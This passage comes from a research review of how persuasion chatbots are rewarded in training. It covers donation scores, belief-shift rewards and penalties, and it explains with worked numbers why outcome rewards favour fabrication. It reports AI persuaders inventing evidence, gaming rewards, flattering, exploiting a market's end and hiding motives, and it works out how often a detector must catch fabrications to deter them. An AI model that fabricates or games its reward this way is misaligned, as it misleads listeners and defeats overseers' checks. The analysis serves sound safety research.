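Zeng and colleagues count a change of mind in either direction, so the measure includes people who agree to donate and then don't, as well as people who refuse and then do. The printed equation uses the change-of-mind symbol for both the first and last scores, but the text makes clear that the first score is for agreement.

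For simplicity, suppose agreement and change of mind are each 0 or 1, and the donation is measured as a share of the $2 maximum.

| What the listener does | Agreement | Donation | Change of mind | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to give $2 and pays it | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agrees to give $1 and pays it | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Agrees, then pays nothing | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Thinks it over and declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
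| Declines, then decides to give $1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

If a listener asks how the charity spends its money, gets accurate answers, and decides to support a local food bank instead, the chatbot receives no reward, even though it helped the person make a good decision. It would have received a reward of 0.2 for getting the same person to promise a donation and then not make it.

The chatbot trained on scores estimated from the text, which were noisier than these. The estimates for agreement and change of mind were even weaker than those for donations. The agreement model explained only about 1.5% of the variation in the human conversations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the change-of-mind model explained about 6%. Zeng and colleagues also tried scoring agreement by strategy rather than by utterance, which often produced higher totals.

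The simulated listener was unreliable as well. In one sample conversation, it calls donating "a fantastic opportunity" after hearing a few general remarks about the charity. When the chatbot asks how much it would like to give, the listener switches to the persuader's role, asking whether $2 would feel comfortable and explaining how many children that could feed. The software still labels this reply as an offer to donate, and the chatbot responds, "Every little bit helps."

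Zeng and colleagues tested each version of the chatbot in 240 conversations. The versions that used the personality estimates generally had higher predicted donations. A version with both the personality estimates and the change-of-mind penalty had the highest predicted donations, as well as fewer or smaller predicted changes of mind. All these results come from the same kind of estimates that the chatbot trained on. They show that the chatbot learned to improve its predicted score, but Zeng and colleagues did not test whether real people donated more or kept more of their promises.

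### Does penalising a change of mind prevent hollow promises?

The penalty makes a broken promise worth less than a kept one, but the weights are too weak to make it worth less than a refusal. Suppose a listener promises $2 and pays with probability q. With a penalty of c for backing out, the average reward is

0.4 + 0.4q − c(1 − q)

With c at 0.2, this average is 0.2 + 0.6q, which is positive even if the listener is certain not to pay, so the chatbot always gains by extracting a promise. If c were 0.6, the average would be q − 0.2, and the chatbot would gain from a promise only if the listener had more than a 20% chance of keeping it. That would give it some reason to leave reluctant people alone.

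However, a larger penalty also increases the chatbot's reward for stopping people from withdrawing after they agree to donate. Turning a withdrawal into a $2 payment adds 0.6 points with the smaller penalty and 1 point with the larger one. The chatbot could earn these points by giving clearer information or by applying pressure, such as reminding someone who is having doubts that they promised to donate. Some people withdraw for good reasons, such as remembering a bill or learning something new about the charity, but the penalty is the same as when someone withdraws because they promised carelessly.

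Because the score comes from the text of the conversation, a chatbot might also learn to keep changes of mind out of the text rather than prevent them. For example, it could say goodbye as soon as the listener agrees, before they can voice any doubts.

A simpler solution would be to drop the agreement score and reward only the money paid. A broken promise would then earn zero, the same as a refusal, and would need no separate penalty. The chatbot would still have a reason to keep people from withdrawing, but a weaker one (0.4 points for a $2 donation). To find out whether any of these rewards discourages people from withdrawing, researchers would have to ask listeners who agreed whether they felt free to change their minds.

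### Human likeness, predicted giving and actual giving

These designs reward two different things, human likeness and predicted giving. Actual giving mostly appears in the evaluation, if at all.

| System | What training rewards | How the researchers measured giving |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Human likeness, with a small bonus for strategies | Private donations by real people |
| Hong and colleagues | Mostly predicted giving, plus recorded donations from the original conversations | Amounts that real people and simulated listeners chose to give |
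| He and colleagues | Predicted giving, from ChatGPT's labels | ChatGPT's labels of simulated conversations |
| Zeng and colleagues | Predicted agreement and giving, minus predicted changes of mind | Predicted rewards in simulated conversations |

A reward for human likeness teaches a chatbot the habits of the people in the data, including telling personal stories, which are false when they come from a chatbot. It also keeps the chatbot fairly close to what those people were willing to say. Rewards for predicted giving remove that limit and favour whatever the predictor classifies as a donation, whether or not a person would have donated.

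Evaluations that rely on predictions can be misleading in the same way. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a list of 31 strategies, including time pressure and scarcity, without training it. Another language model judged that half of the simulated listeners who had started out as explicit non-donors intended to donate after talking to this chatbot, compared with 8% for GPT-4o without the list. Real people who are set against giving may be much harder to persuade.

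Training on actual giving would avoid this problem, but it is slow and expensive because donations vary so much from person to person. Researchers would need about 285 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the two best versions of PersRFI (72% against 61% of people donating). Reinforcement learning also involves a great many smaller comparisons between replies. A language model can instead estimate a donation in seconds for a fraction of a cent.

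## How is a change of opinion turned into a reward?

Someone has to report an opinion as a number before it can be used as a reward, whereas a donation is already a number. The usual reward is belief shift, the final stated belief minus the initial one. Training methods differ mainly in who states the belief and how often.

### Who states the belief

The most direct way to measure a change of opinion is to ask people. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, asked people how far they agreed with a political statement, gave them a text to read for at least 45 seconds, and asked again. Researchers can also ask during a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports 255 conversations in which people stated their belief at every turn while GPT-5 tried to persuade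 them. Their answers showed shifts within a conversation that a before-and-after comparison misses.

People's answers can also change for reasons other than persuasion. In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, the average answer moved by 0.056 points among people who read a neutral text. It moved by 0.103 points with one of the trained models, so more than half of that change might have occurred without the model.

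For reinforcement learning, researchers mostly use a simulated listener. They can ask it for a rating, as they would ask a person, or look at the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". They can also train a reward model to predict the change of opinion from the text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained one on conversations with people.

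### Dividing the credit for one conversation

Suppose a persuader argues that a town should close its high street to cars. The listener's agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3 at the start and 0.7 after three turns, so the belief shift is 0.4. There are at least three ways to divide this 0.4 among the persuader's replies.

| Persuader's reply | Belief afterwards | Whole conversation | This turn only | This turn and later ones |
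|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a survey in which shopkeepers reported higher sales after a similar closure | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Says that only selfish drivers object | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Explains that disabled drivers would keep their parking spaces | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the reward covers the whole conversation, the insult gets the same reward as the other two replies, even though it set the persuader back. If the conversation's opinion shift is larger than the average of 0.2 for other conversations on the same topic, training makes all three replies more likely. The error can average out over many conversations, because those with insults should end with slightly smaller shifts, but that takes a lot of data.

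A reward for each turn penalises the insult immediately, but it undervalues replies that only help later. If the persuader had first asked what worried the listener, and so learned about the parking spaces, that question might have received no reward. Counting later turns as well gives the question some credit, but it also credits the insult for the recovery that followed.

If the persuader had made up the survey, rewarding each turn would only teach the model more efficiently that the invention works.

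### Rewarding the final stance

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a persuader on where the listener ends up. The listener chooses one of seven stances on a claim, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7). The reward is

r = v(a) − v̂(μ₀)

where v(a) is the score for the stance a that the listener chooses after the message, and v̂(μ₀) is the score the persuader could expect from the listener's prior beliefs. On the seven-point scale, moving a listener from 3 to 5 is a gain of 2. (Taken literally, the printed definition of v̂ is the highest score available, which would rule out any gain. The positive gains that Cheng and You report only make sense if it is the listener's starting stance.)

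The framework comes from Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. The theory assumes that the persuader is truthful and commits in advance to a rule for what to disclose. Cheng and You describe their aim as truthful persuasion that improves people's welfare, but their reward doesn't enforce truthfulness, because the trained model can write any text and v depends only on the listener's stance.

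Cheng and You trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 2,700 examples from debate websites and earlier persuasion research. A larger Llama model played the listener and did not change during training. In tests on 475 examples, the small model shifted the listener's opinion by an average of 0.21 points over three rounds before training. Training with either PPO or GRPO nearly doubled that to 0.38, which was still much less than the 1.27 points the much larger DeepSeek-R1 achieved over three rounds without this training. With only one message, the small model's average shift was close to zero before and after training (−0.01 and 0.03).

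The models in these experiments mostly appealed to evidence, credibility and the impact of a proposal, according to labels from a language model. This is more encouraging than threats and guilt trips would be, but an appeal to evidence gets the same label whether or not the evidence exists.

### Rewarding each reply

Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, reward each reply by how far it moves the listener. Their method also tries to correct for agreeable listeners. Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so after each turn the simulated listener rates its agreement with both, from 0 to 4. The combined score is

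S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

A listener who rates both "the town should close the street" and "the town should not close the street" 3 gets a score of 0.5, the same as a listener with no opinion. To score 1, a listener must fully accept the claim and fully reject its opposite.

Han and colleagues then divide each rise by the greatest rise that was still possible, and each fall by the greatest possible fall. In the high-street example, the three replies would earn 0.2/0.7, −0.1/0.5 and 0.3/0.6, or about 0.29, −0.20 and 0.50. Han and colleagues scale the changes this way because it is harder to increase agreement that is already high. The persuader therefore earns three times as much for moving a near-supporter from 0.75 to 1 as for moving an opponent from 0.25 to 0.5.

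ToMAP is named after theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. Before the persuader replies, it lists three likely objections, and a small classifier estimates how much the listener agrees with each. Han and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter persuaders on topics from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They told the simulated listener to start out opposed.

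For the persuader based on the model Qwen2.5-3B, the average shift over three turns was 8.4 percentage points before training, 14.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 19.2 when the persuader also received the information about objections. Giving this information to the untrained model made almost no difference (8.2), so the persuader had to learn to use it.

The persuader with ordinary training increasingly repeated itself. In ten-turn conversations its early gains levelled off and then partly reversed, while the ToMAP persuader continued to gain and finished 10.6 points ahead. Judging by GPT-4o's labels, the ToMAP persuader looked for common ground, conceded points and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model, and relied less on emotive rhetoric and social appeals.

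A reward for changing opinions can therefore encourage a persuader to engage with what the listener thinks. It doesn't do so reliably. Wei and colleagues found that training on the outcome alone also led to effective but misaligned shortcuts. GPT-4o labelled the form of the arguments, so its labels can't rule out false claims in ToMAP's concessions and rebuttals.

### Questioning the listener in private

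A listener's reply may not reveal everything the listener thinks. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, introduced a method, PROBE-RPO, that measures a simulated listener's attitude separately from its replies. After each turn, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions:

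- Does the persuader understand what worries me?
- Is the persuader persuasive?
- Am I more open to the proposal than before?

The software reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each question, subtracts the second from the first, and discards the copy. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.1, the score is 0.7. The average of the three scores is the belief B, which lies between −1 and 1, and the reward for turn t is

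r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2

In one test conversation, the persuader plays a laboratory manager who wants a senior scientist to register a study plan and repeat an experiment before submitting an important paper. The scientist's hidden profile calls for resisting pressure, however good the argument.

| Persuader's reply | Understands me | Persuasive | More open | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what is behind the concern | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.000 |
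| Presents the plan as a matter of credibility, not bureaucracy | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.96 | 0.010 |
| Proposes a specific 30-day procedure | 0.99 | −0.64 | 1.00 | 0.716 |
| Hands the decision back to the scientist | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.242 |
| Calls it a shared choice; the scientist accepts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.032 |

The third and fourth replies earn almost the entire reward. PROBE-RPO also credits each reply with the changes that come after it, so the opening question gets some credit too. Most readings are close to −1 or 1, as they are here, so the measure may miss a listener who becomes slightly less doubtful.

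Liu and colleagues add these turn rewards, at half weight, to a reward for how the conversation ends. Full acceptance scores 3, conditional acceptance 1, no decision −1 and rejection −3. A language model judge adds or subtracts up to 2 points based on how the chatbot asks about concerns, responds to them and changes its approach after resistance.

The turn rewards add up to at most half a point over a whole conversation, but they help training when the final reward provides no signal. GRPO compares four conversations for each scenario, so the final reward provides no signal if it is the same for all four. This happened in 21% of groups in a run without turn rewards. When final rewards tied in training with turn rewards, the turn rewards still separated the conversations in 83% of the tied groups.

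Liu and colleagues tested the persuaders on 120 scenarios, such as a disagreement over medical treatment or a workplace policy. All the trained versions started from Qwen3-4B.

| Reward used in training | Full acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Final decision | 24.2% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Final decision and judge | 35.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
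| Turn rewards only | 19.2% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| All three (PROBE-RPO) | 52.5% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

Most of the improvement came from listeners who would otherwise have remained undecided, and rejections did not become rarer. Giving the turn rewards full instead of half weight reduced full acceptance to 30.0%, even though the listeners' final belief scores were just as high. Across 5,108 replies, explaining who would do what and when had the strongest link to acceptance but went with the lowest turn rewards. Open questions went with the highest turn rewards but had no clear link to acceptance. A model trained only to raise these belief scores can learn to make listeners feel understood without reaching an agreement.

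None of the three questions is about whether the persuader told the truth or applied pressure. Liu and colleagues' formula could include a question about whether the person felt pressured, with a "yes" lowering the reward, but they did not use one. In one of their scenarios, a hospital's chief medical officer wants a doctor to adopt a new treatment protocol. The officer knows that the accreditation body has flagged the doctor's unit and that the hospital could lose its trauma designation. The doctor reacts badly to any hint of an administrative motive, so the persuader may get a higher reward by hiding the real reason.

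### Learning from people's ratings

Dalmiere and colleagues used people's belief shifts, but not as a reward during live conversations. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had already been modified to refuse fewer requests, in three stages.

1. They trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, because it was still refusing to write persuasively.
2. They used supervised tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples, on persuasive arguments collected by the AI company Anthropic.
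3. They used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse examples. Each pair contained two arguments for the same claim from Anthropic's collection. The winner was the one that had changed readers' ratings more, by a margin of over two points.

The last stage minimises

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where h measures how much training has raised the probability of the winning argument relative to the losing one (as a difference in logarithms), and τ sets the target. Once the researchers have selected a pair, only the order matters. An argument that won by three points has the same target as one that won by five.

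The researchers then randomly assigned 835 people in the United States to read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. The control was a neutral text. The other texts were personalised to the reader and came from GPT-4 or from the model after one of the three stages.

| Source of the text | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
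| Conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| With supervised tuning added | 0.178 |
| With preference optimisation added | 0.185 |

Supervised tuning increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations, a statistically significant difference. Preference optimisation, the last stage, added only 0.03, which was not significant, but Dalmiere and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove it had no effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a loss of 0.05 points to a gain of 0.06. Supervised tuning added 0.08 points, so a useful improvement from preference optimisation remains possible.

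The last stage may have added little because its pairs came from the same collection as the supervised examples, and so may have contained little new information. Another possible reason is that the researchers chose the training settings for coherence, as judged by a language model, rather than for persuasiveness. The experiment tested static texts, so it is weak evidence about rewards in conversations, where a persuader can respond to objections.

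### A shift towards the truth or away from it

Belief shift measures how far the listener moves towards the persuader's goal. If that goal is a false belief, the persuader scores higher the more it misleads the listener.

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) starts with a fact, such as the capital of a country, and gives the persuader a false alternative. The persuader's success rate is the share of cases in which the listener, a language model, gives the false answer. This is a reasonable way to test how well a model resists misinformation, but as a training reward it would reward the persuader only for misleading the listener.

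People can be misled about as easily as they can be corrected, at least on some subjects. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model argued either for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. It changed average belief substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing against the theory. Participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the theory. A listener's opinion of the persuader, which PROBE-RPO includes in its reward, may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy.

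When a claim is factual, a developer could compare the final belief with the right answer. But most of the claims in the training data used by Cheng and You and by Han and colleagues are contested opinions, which have no agreed answer. For these, as for donation appeals, the developer would have to check the persuader's individual statements.

### Conviction, agreeableness and forgetting

A listener can also give the answer the persuader wants without believing it. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) used a language model to judge whether listeners that gave a false answer presented it as fact or merely went along with the request, for example by adding "as requested" or "in this hypothetical scenario". In one group of attacks, the model classified 79.1% of the successes as adopted beliefs and 20.9% as compliance. More complex attacks produced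 a larger share of compliance. A reward based only on whether the listener gives the false answer would score both kinds of success the same.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested six models and found that 82.5% of belief changes in the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, came at the first persuasive message. A persuader trained on such a listener would gain little reward from learning a second argument. Asking about the opposite claim too, as Han and colleagues do, catches listeners that agree with everything, but not one that infers which side the persuader is on and answers both questions to match. Private questions have a similar weakness, because the same model answers them after reading the same conversation.

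It is also uncertain how far success with one simulated listener carries over to other models or to people. Cheng and You's untrained persuader moved one listener model by 0.21 points and another by 1.34, a much larger difference than training made. After ordinary reinforcement learning against a different listener, Han and colleagues' Qwen persuader shifted the model Phi-4 by an average of 16.2 points, down from 21.5, though their Llama persuader improved. Against two new listeners, PROBE-RPO did better than the untrained models it was compared with, but Liu and colleagues have not tested it with people. Cheng and You's 45 annotators read transcripts and found the listener's changes of stance broadly reasonable, and experts who read transcripts from Han and colleagues' study matched the listener's final rating 78% of the time. This suggests that the ratings fit the conversations, but a person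 in the listener's place might have responded differently.

Finally, these rewards measure belief during the conversation or as soon as it ends. Dalmiere and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after each text, so their experiment cannot show how long the changes lasted. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy belief, but a reward calculated before the correction would have counted the full increase. If a trainer instead measured belief after the listener had heard a rebuttal, the chatbot would earn much less reward for citing an invented survey that the rebuttal exposed, but would still be rewarded for an argument that withstood the rebuttal.

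## Why can a reward for persuasion favour dishonest tactics?

An outcome reward contains no instruction to lie, but it can still train a chatbot to lie more often.

### How selection strengthens fabrication

Suppose developers use GRPO to train a chatbot to convince people that a charity spends its money well, and reward it for how far people's beliefs shift. In this example, which uses made-up numbers, GRPO compares a group of four messages.

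| Message | Belief shift | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the charity's work | 0.30 | −1.2 |
| Cites the charity's real accounts | 0.35 | −0.8 |
| Cites an audit that does not exist | 0.55 | +0.8 |
| Cites the same audit and an invented survey | 0.60 | +1.2 |

The advantage is the reward after GRPO has adjusted it for the group, whose rewards here have an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage depends partly on how developers calculate the standard deviation. The other common formula would give advantages of about ±1.0 and ±0.7.

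Training on these advantages will make the chatbot cite imaginary audits more often. It will also make the chatbot cite the real accounts less often, even though they persuaded the listener somewhat, because they scored below their group's average. Nobody asked the chatbot to lie, but the calculation does not take into account whether a message contains a lie.

Training can reinforce fabrication even when it makes a reply only slightly more persuasive. GRPO divides reward differences by the spread within the group, so belief shifts of 0.435, 0.440, 0.460 and 0.465 would produce the same advantages as shifts with gaps ten times as large. With gaps this small, though, random variation would often make honest replies score above fabricated ones, so fabrication would spread more slowly.

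The reward favours whatever persuades, whether or not it is honest. If the accounts had been more convincing than the audit, training would have strengthened the honest message, and Wei and colleagues found that logical appeals were also associated with larger belief shifts. The same selection can act on tactics other than false claims. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a reward for cheap, quick deals to select the emotions that a haggling chatbot displays.

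### The break-even condition for a penalty

Developers can subtract a penalty c from the reward when a judge detects a fabrication. If the fabrication adds g to the reward and the judge detects it with probability d, fabricating pays on average whenever

g > c · d

Suppose g is 0.20 and c is 0.3, the penalty Wei and colleagues used. Fabricating then lowers the expected reward only if the judge detects more than two thirds of fabrications. With a penalty below 0.20, fabricating would raise the expected reward even if the judge caught every fabrication.

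How common fabrication becomes also depends on the drift term. With the usual measure of drift (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the policy that maximises E[r] − β · D multiplies each message's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 10% of the starting model's messages contain a fabrication, β is 0.05, and the messages otherwise earn the same reward.

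| Fabrications detected | Average gain from fabricating | Messages with a fabrication after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 23% |
| 67% | 0 | 10% |
| 90% | −0.07 | 3% |

A judge that catches half of the fabrications prevents most of the increase, but the chatbot still fabricates more than twice as often as it did before training.

This calculation assumes every fabrication is equally easy to detect. Suppose the judge catches 90% of invented statistics but only 20% of invented personal stories. An invented statistic then loses 0.07 on average while an invented story gains 0.14, so training would replace invented statistics with invented stories. False alarms also weaken the penalty. If the judge wrongly flags honest messages with probability f, the condition becomes g > c · (d − f). With false alarms at 10%, the judge in the first example would have to detect 77%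 of fabrications instead of 67%.

Wei and colleagues subtract the penalty only once for each type of forbidden tactic in a conversation, however often the chatbot uses it. After one invented fact, a second adds no further penalty, though it may make detection more likely.

### Persuasion without a single lie

Even a perfect ban on false statements would not protect the listener. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which introduced the theory behind Cheng and You's reward, shows why with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

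The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put this probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The judge knows how the investigation works, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result honestly.

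Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results would be as follows:

| Result and verdict | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
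| Points to guilt, judge convicts | 30 | 30 |
| Points to innocence, judge acquits | 0 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants with an incriminating result are guilty, so the judge puts the probability of guilt for each at exactly 0.5, just enough to convict. The conviction rate rises to 60%, although the prosecutor reported every result truthfully and the judge reasoned correctly.

This investigation doesn't help the judge, because it leads to the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as acquitting everyone. A fully informative investigation would lead to the right verdict in all 100, but it would give a prosecutor trained on convictions half the reward. Real listeners may do worse than the judge, because they often don't know how a persuader selected its evidence and may mistake a charity's best year for a typical one.

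The theory also implies that a persuader cannot shift a rational listener's belief on average. The judge's belief is 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in the other 60%, so it still averages 0.3, as it would under any investigation. A reward for belief shift would average zero with this judge, but a reward for a decision, such as a verdict or a purchase, could still rise. If a chatbot keeps producing positive belief shifts, its listeners either underrated its claims at the start or are not making enough allowance for its motives.

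Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other rules of communication, even ones that permit lying, would win the prosecutor more convictions. Lies can push convictions above 60% only if the judge is too trusting. For example, a judge who believed every accusation would convict all 100 defendants.

### How trusting are listeners?

Language models choosing between products can be easily swayed by false claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models pairs of listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features. When the padded listing had just one invented feature, the most cautious model preferred it 80% of the time, and the other three preferred it at least 95% of the time. The models could not check the features, but a simulated listener used in training often can't either.

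People also struggle to recognise a lie from the way someone tells it. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, paid students to record convincing videos about real and made-up news events. Viewers believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. The students had expected a much bigger difference, 67% against 51%.

That mistake seems to keep some people honest. In a further experiment, students chose whether to record a true or a false video, and a false one paid double. 81% chose to lie when they were paid whether or not anyone believed them, but only 33% did when they had to convince a viewer to get the money. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because the reward depends on how well a lie actually works, whatever the speaker expects.

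### Fact-checking

Checking a persuader's claims makes honesty earn more reward than lying if the penalty for detected lies is large enough. Fabrication should decline once the detection rate exceeds the break-even value g/c, where g is the reward gained by fabricating and c is the penalty when a fabrication is detected. Any remaining fabrications should be of kinds that checkers tend to miss.

Warning the listener about some lies, without penalising the persuader, can lead the persuader to lie more. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) analyses a persuader who commits to a rule for when to lie and a listener who learns about some of the lies. In the prosecutor's case, suppose the prosecutor simply declares each defendant guilty or innocent. Without lie detection, the prosecutor's best rule is to lie about 43% of innocent defendants. If the judge learns of 30% of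 lies, the best rule is to lie about 61% of innocent defendants, because an accusation that hasn't been flagged is more credible and the prosecutor can lie more often and still be believed. The same number of lies go undetected, the conviction rate stays at 60%, and the judge is no better off. With these numbers, the judge benefits only if the detection rate is above 57%.

In a related model, in which the detector can also make false accusations, *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* finds that lying first rises and then falls as detection improves. People may not behave this way. In a laboratory experiment, Samad found that fact-checking did not make participants lie more often, which is consistent with an aversion to lying. Earlier training may make a chatbot somewhat reluctant to lie, but an outcome reward does nothing to preserve that reluctance.

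### Repeat customers and refunds

A lie that wins one sale can lose later ones. Suppose a lie adds $2 to the seller's profit, but half of the buyers discover it and never return. If a loyal buyer would have brought in another $5 of profit, the lie costs the seller $2.50 in expected future profit, which is more than it gains. If that buyer would have brought in only $3 more, the expected loss is $1.50 and the lie is profitable. Honesty should therefore increase with the value of future business and decline as the relationship nears its end.

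In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found signs of the second effect in a simulated market with ten rounds of trading, where GPT-4o played the sellers without additional training. The researchers asked the sellers for their plans, and every plan was to take advantage of the market's approaching end. A chatbot rewarded only for the first sale is always in this position, because later purchases can't affect its score.

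Refunds can make honesty more profitable than lying, even in the last round. In Lei and colleagues' market, a seller makes $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Sellers can also offer an $8 guarantee, which they forfeit if a deceived buyer successfully complains. If a lying seller forfeits it with probability p, lying earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, so honesty earns more once p is above one quarter. This is the same break-even condition, with a gain of $2 and a penalty of $8. In the simulations, guarantees reduced misrepresented products from an average of about 46 out of 357 sales to 14 out of 462. They had little effect when the researchers told sellers that a price war was under way. Each average comes from only five runs.

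Training should make a chatbot more honest if the reward comes after the buyer has used the product. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated shoppers in *RLHS*. They first trained a chatbot on ratings that shoppers gave straight after the conversation. The ratings rose while the shoppers' actual outcomes got worse, and in one example the chatbot falsely told a shopper that two products had the 8K resolution they wanted. When shoppers instead gave their ratings after learning whether the product met their needs, outcomes improved, and the chatbot admitted that none of the products had 8K. Late feedback works only for lies that buyers eventually discover, so a false claim that food is organic might never lower a rating.

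A penalty for lying must also influence the model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues reduced the reputation and sales of untrained models acting as merchants when buyers complained, but this alone barely changed how much the models fabricated. Fabrication fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, after the researchers added a lasting note to the context that prompted merchants to reconsider their recent behaviour whenever their score fell. Reinforcement learning doesn't require the model to connect the penalty with its behaviour, because training directly changes the probabilities of its responses.

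### Listeners who discount flattery

The value of flattery, g, depends on how the listener takes it. If the listener ignores it, g is zero and the reward does not favour flattery. If praise makes the listener suspicious, g is negative and flattery should become less common during training. A chatbot that trains with a vain simulated listener may learn to flatter, and then do badly with people who recognise the flattery as insincere.

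General distrust is less useful because it also hurts honest persuaders. In Lei and colleagues' theoretical analysis, buyers who expect deception refuse to buy anything advertised as high-quality without a guarantee. Sellers then can't profit from lying or from making good products, so only low-quality goods are sold. Stubborn listeners, by contrast, may increase the reward for inventing evidence if they demand more of it without checking it. Wei and colleagues' chatbots fabricated more when they trained with a stubborn simulated juror.

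### Tactics the model never tries

Training can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. If 1% of its messages contain a fabrication, a group of four messages will include one about 4% of the time. If 25% do, a group will include one about 68% of the time. A model that rarely fabricates should therefore take longer to learn that fabrication raises its reward, and larger groups or longer training should make it more likely to learn this.

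The drift term similarly makes the final rate of fabrication depend on the starting rate. In the earlier calculation without detection, a model that began with fabrications in 10% of its messages ended with them in 86%. A model that began at 0.1% would end at about 5%, and one that never fabricated before training would not start.

Current models often already tend towards dishonest tactics when training begins. Wei and colleagues' models made about one fabricated claim per conversation before any training on persuasion. Yang and colleagues' merchants, under competitive pressure, had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% even when told to be honest.

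## Which tactics grow when only a change of belief is rewarded?

Inventing evidence is the tactic that most clearly increases. When Wei and colleagues trained persuaders with a reward only for changing the listener's belief, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. The persuaders also more often distorted real evidence and told the listener what to conclude. Researchers know much less about emotional pressure, false urgency and flattery, because few studies have counted these tactics before and after such training.

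### A courtroom with a fixed list of evidence

In an open debate, it can be hard to tell whether a persuader has made up a fact or recalled an obscure one. Wei and colleagues made fabrications easier to spot by using 1,221 criminal trials that London's Old Bailey heard between 1674 and 1913, each with a numbered list of evidence. The persuader plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list. A simulated juror sees only a description of the case and whatever the prosecutor presents. If the prosecutor mentions a witness or document that is in neither the list nor the description, it is a fabrication.

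A conversation has three rounds. In each round the prosecutor writes an argument of about 500 words, and the juror replies and states the probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor reads the reply before arguing again. The reward is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · r_f

where μ₃ − μ₀ is the shift in the juror's belief in guilt over the three rounds and r_f is a small bonus for laying out the answer correctly.

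The main persuaders were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,121 of the trials and kept the other 100 for testing. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played either a neutral juror, who starts at a belief of 0.5, or a stubborn juror, who starts at 0.1 and has instructions to demand decisive, corroborated proof.

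The prosecutor was instructed to "Be honest about what you present", so the fabrications broke an explicit rule. According to the juror's instructions, the prosecutor may leave evidence out, but any evidence the prosecutor reveals is always true, so this juror had no reason to doubt an invented witness. A real jury would also hear from the defence and could ask to see the document. The experiment shows which tactics training produces when nobody checks the evidence, and it may overstate how well the same inventions would work on a listener who can check it.

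A copy of the juror model also served as the auditor, which checked every conversation for each of the 42 strategies. For fabrication, it listed each invented fact so that the researchers could count them. The auditor's findings did not affect the reward in these runs.

### From one invented claim to more than six

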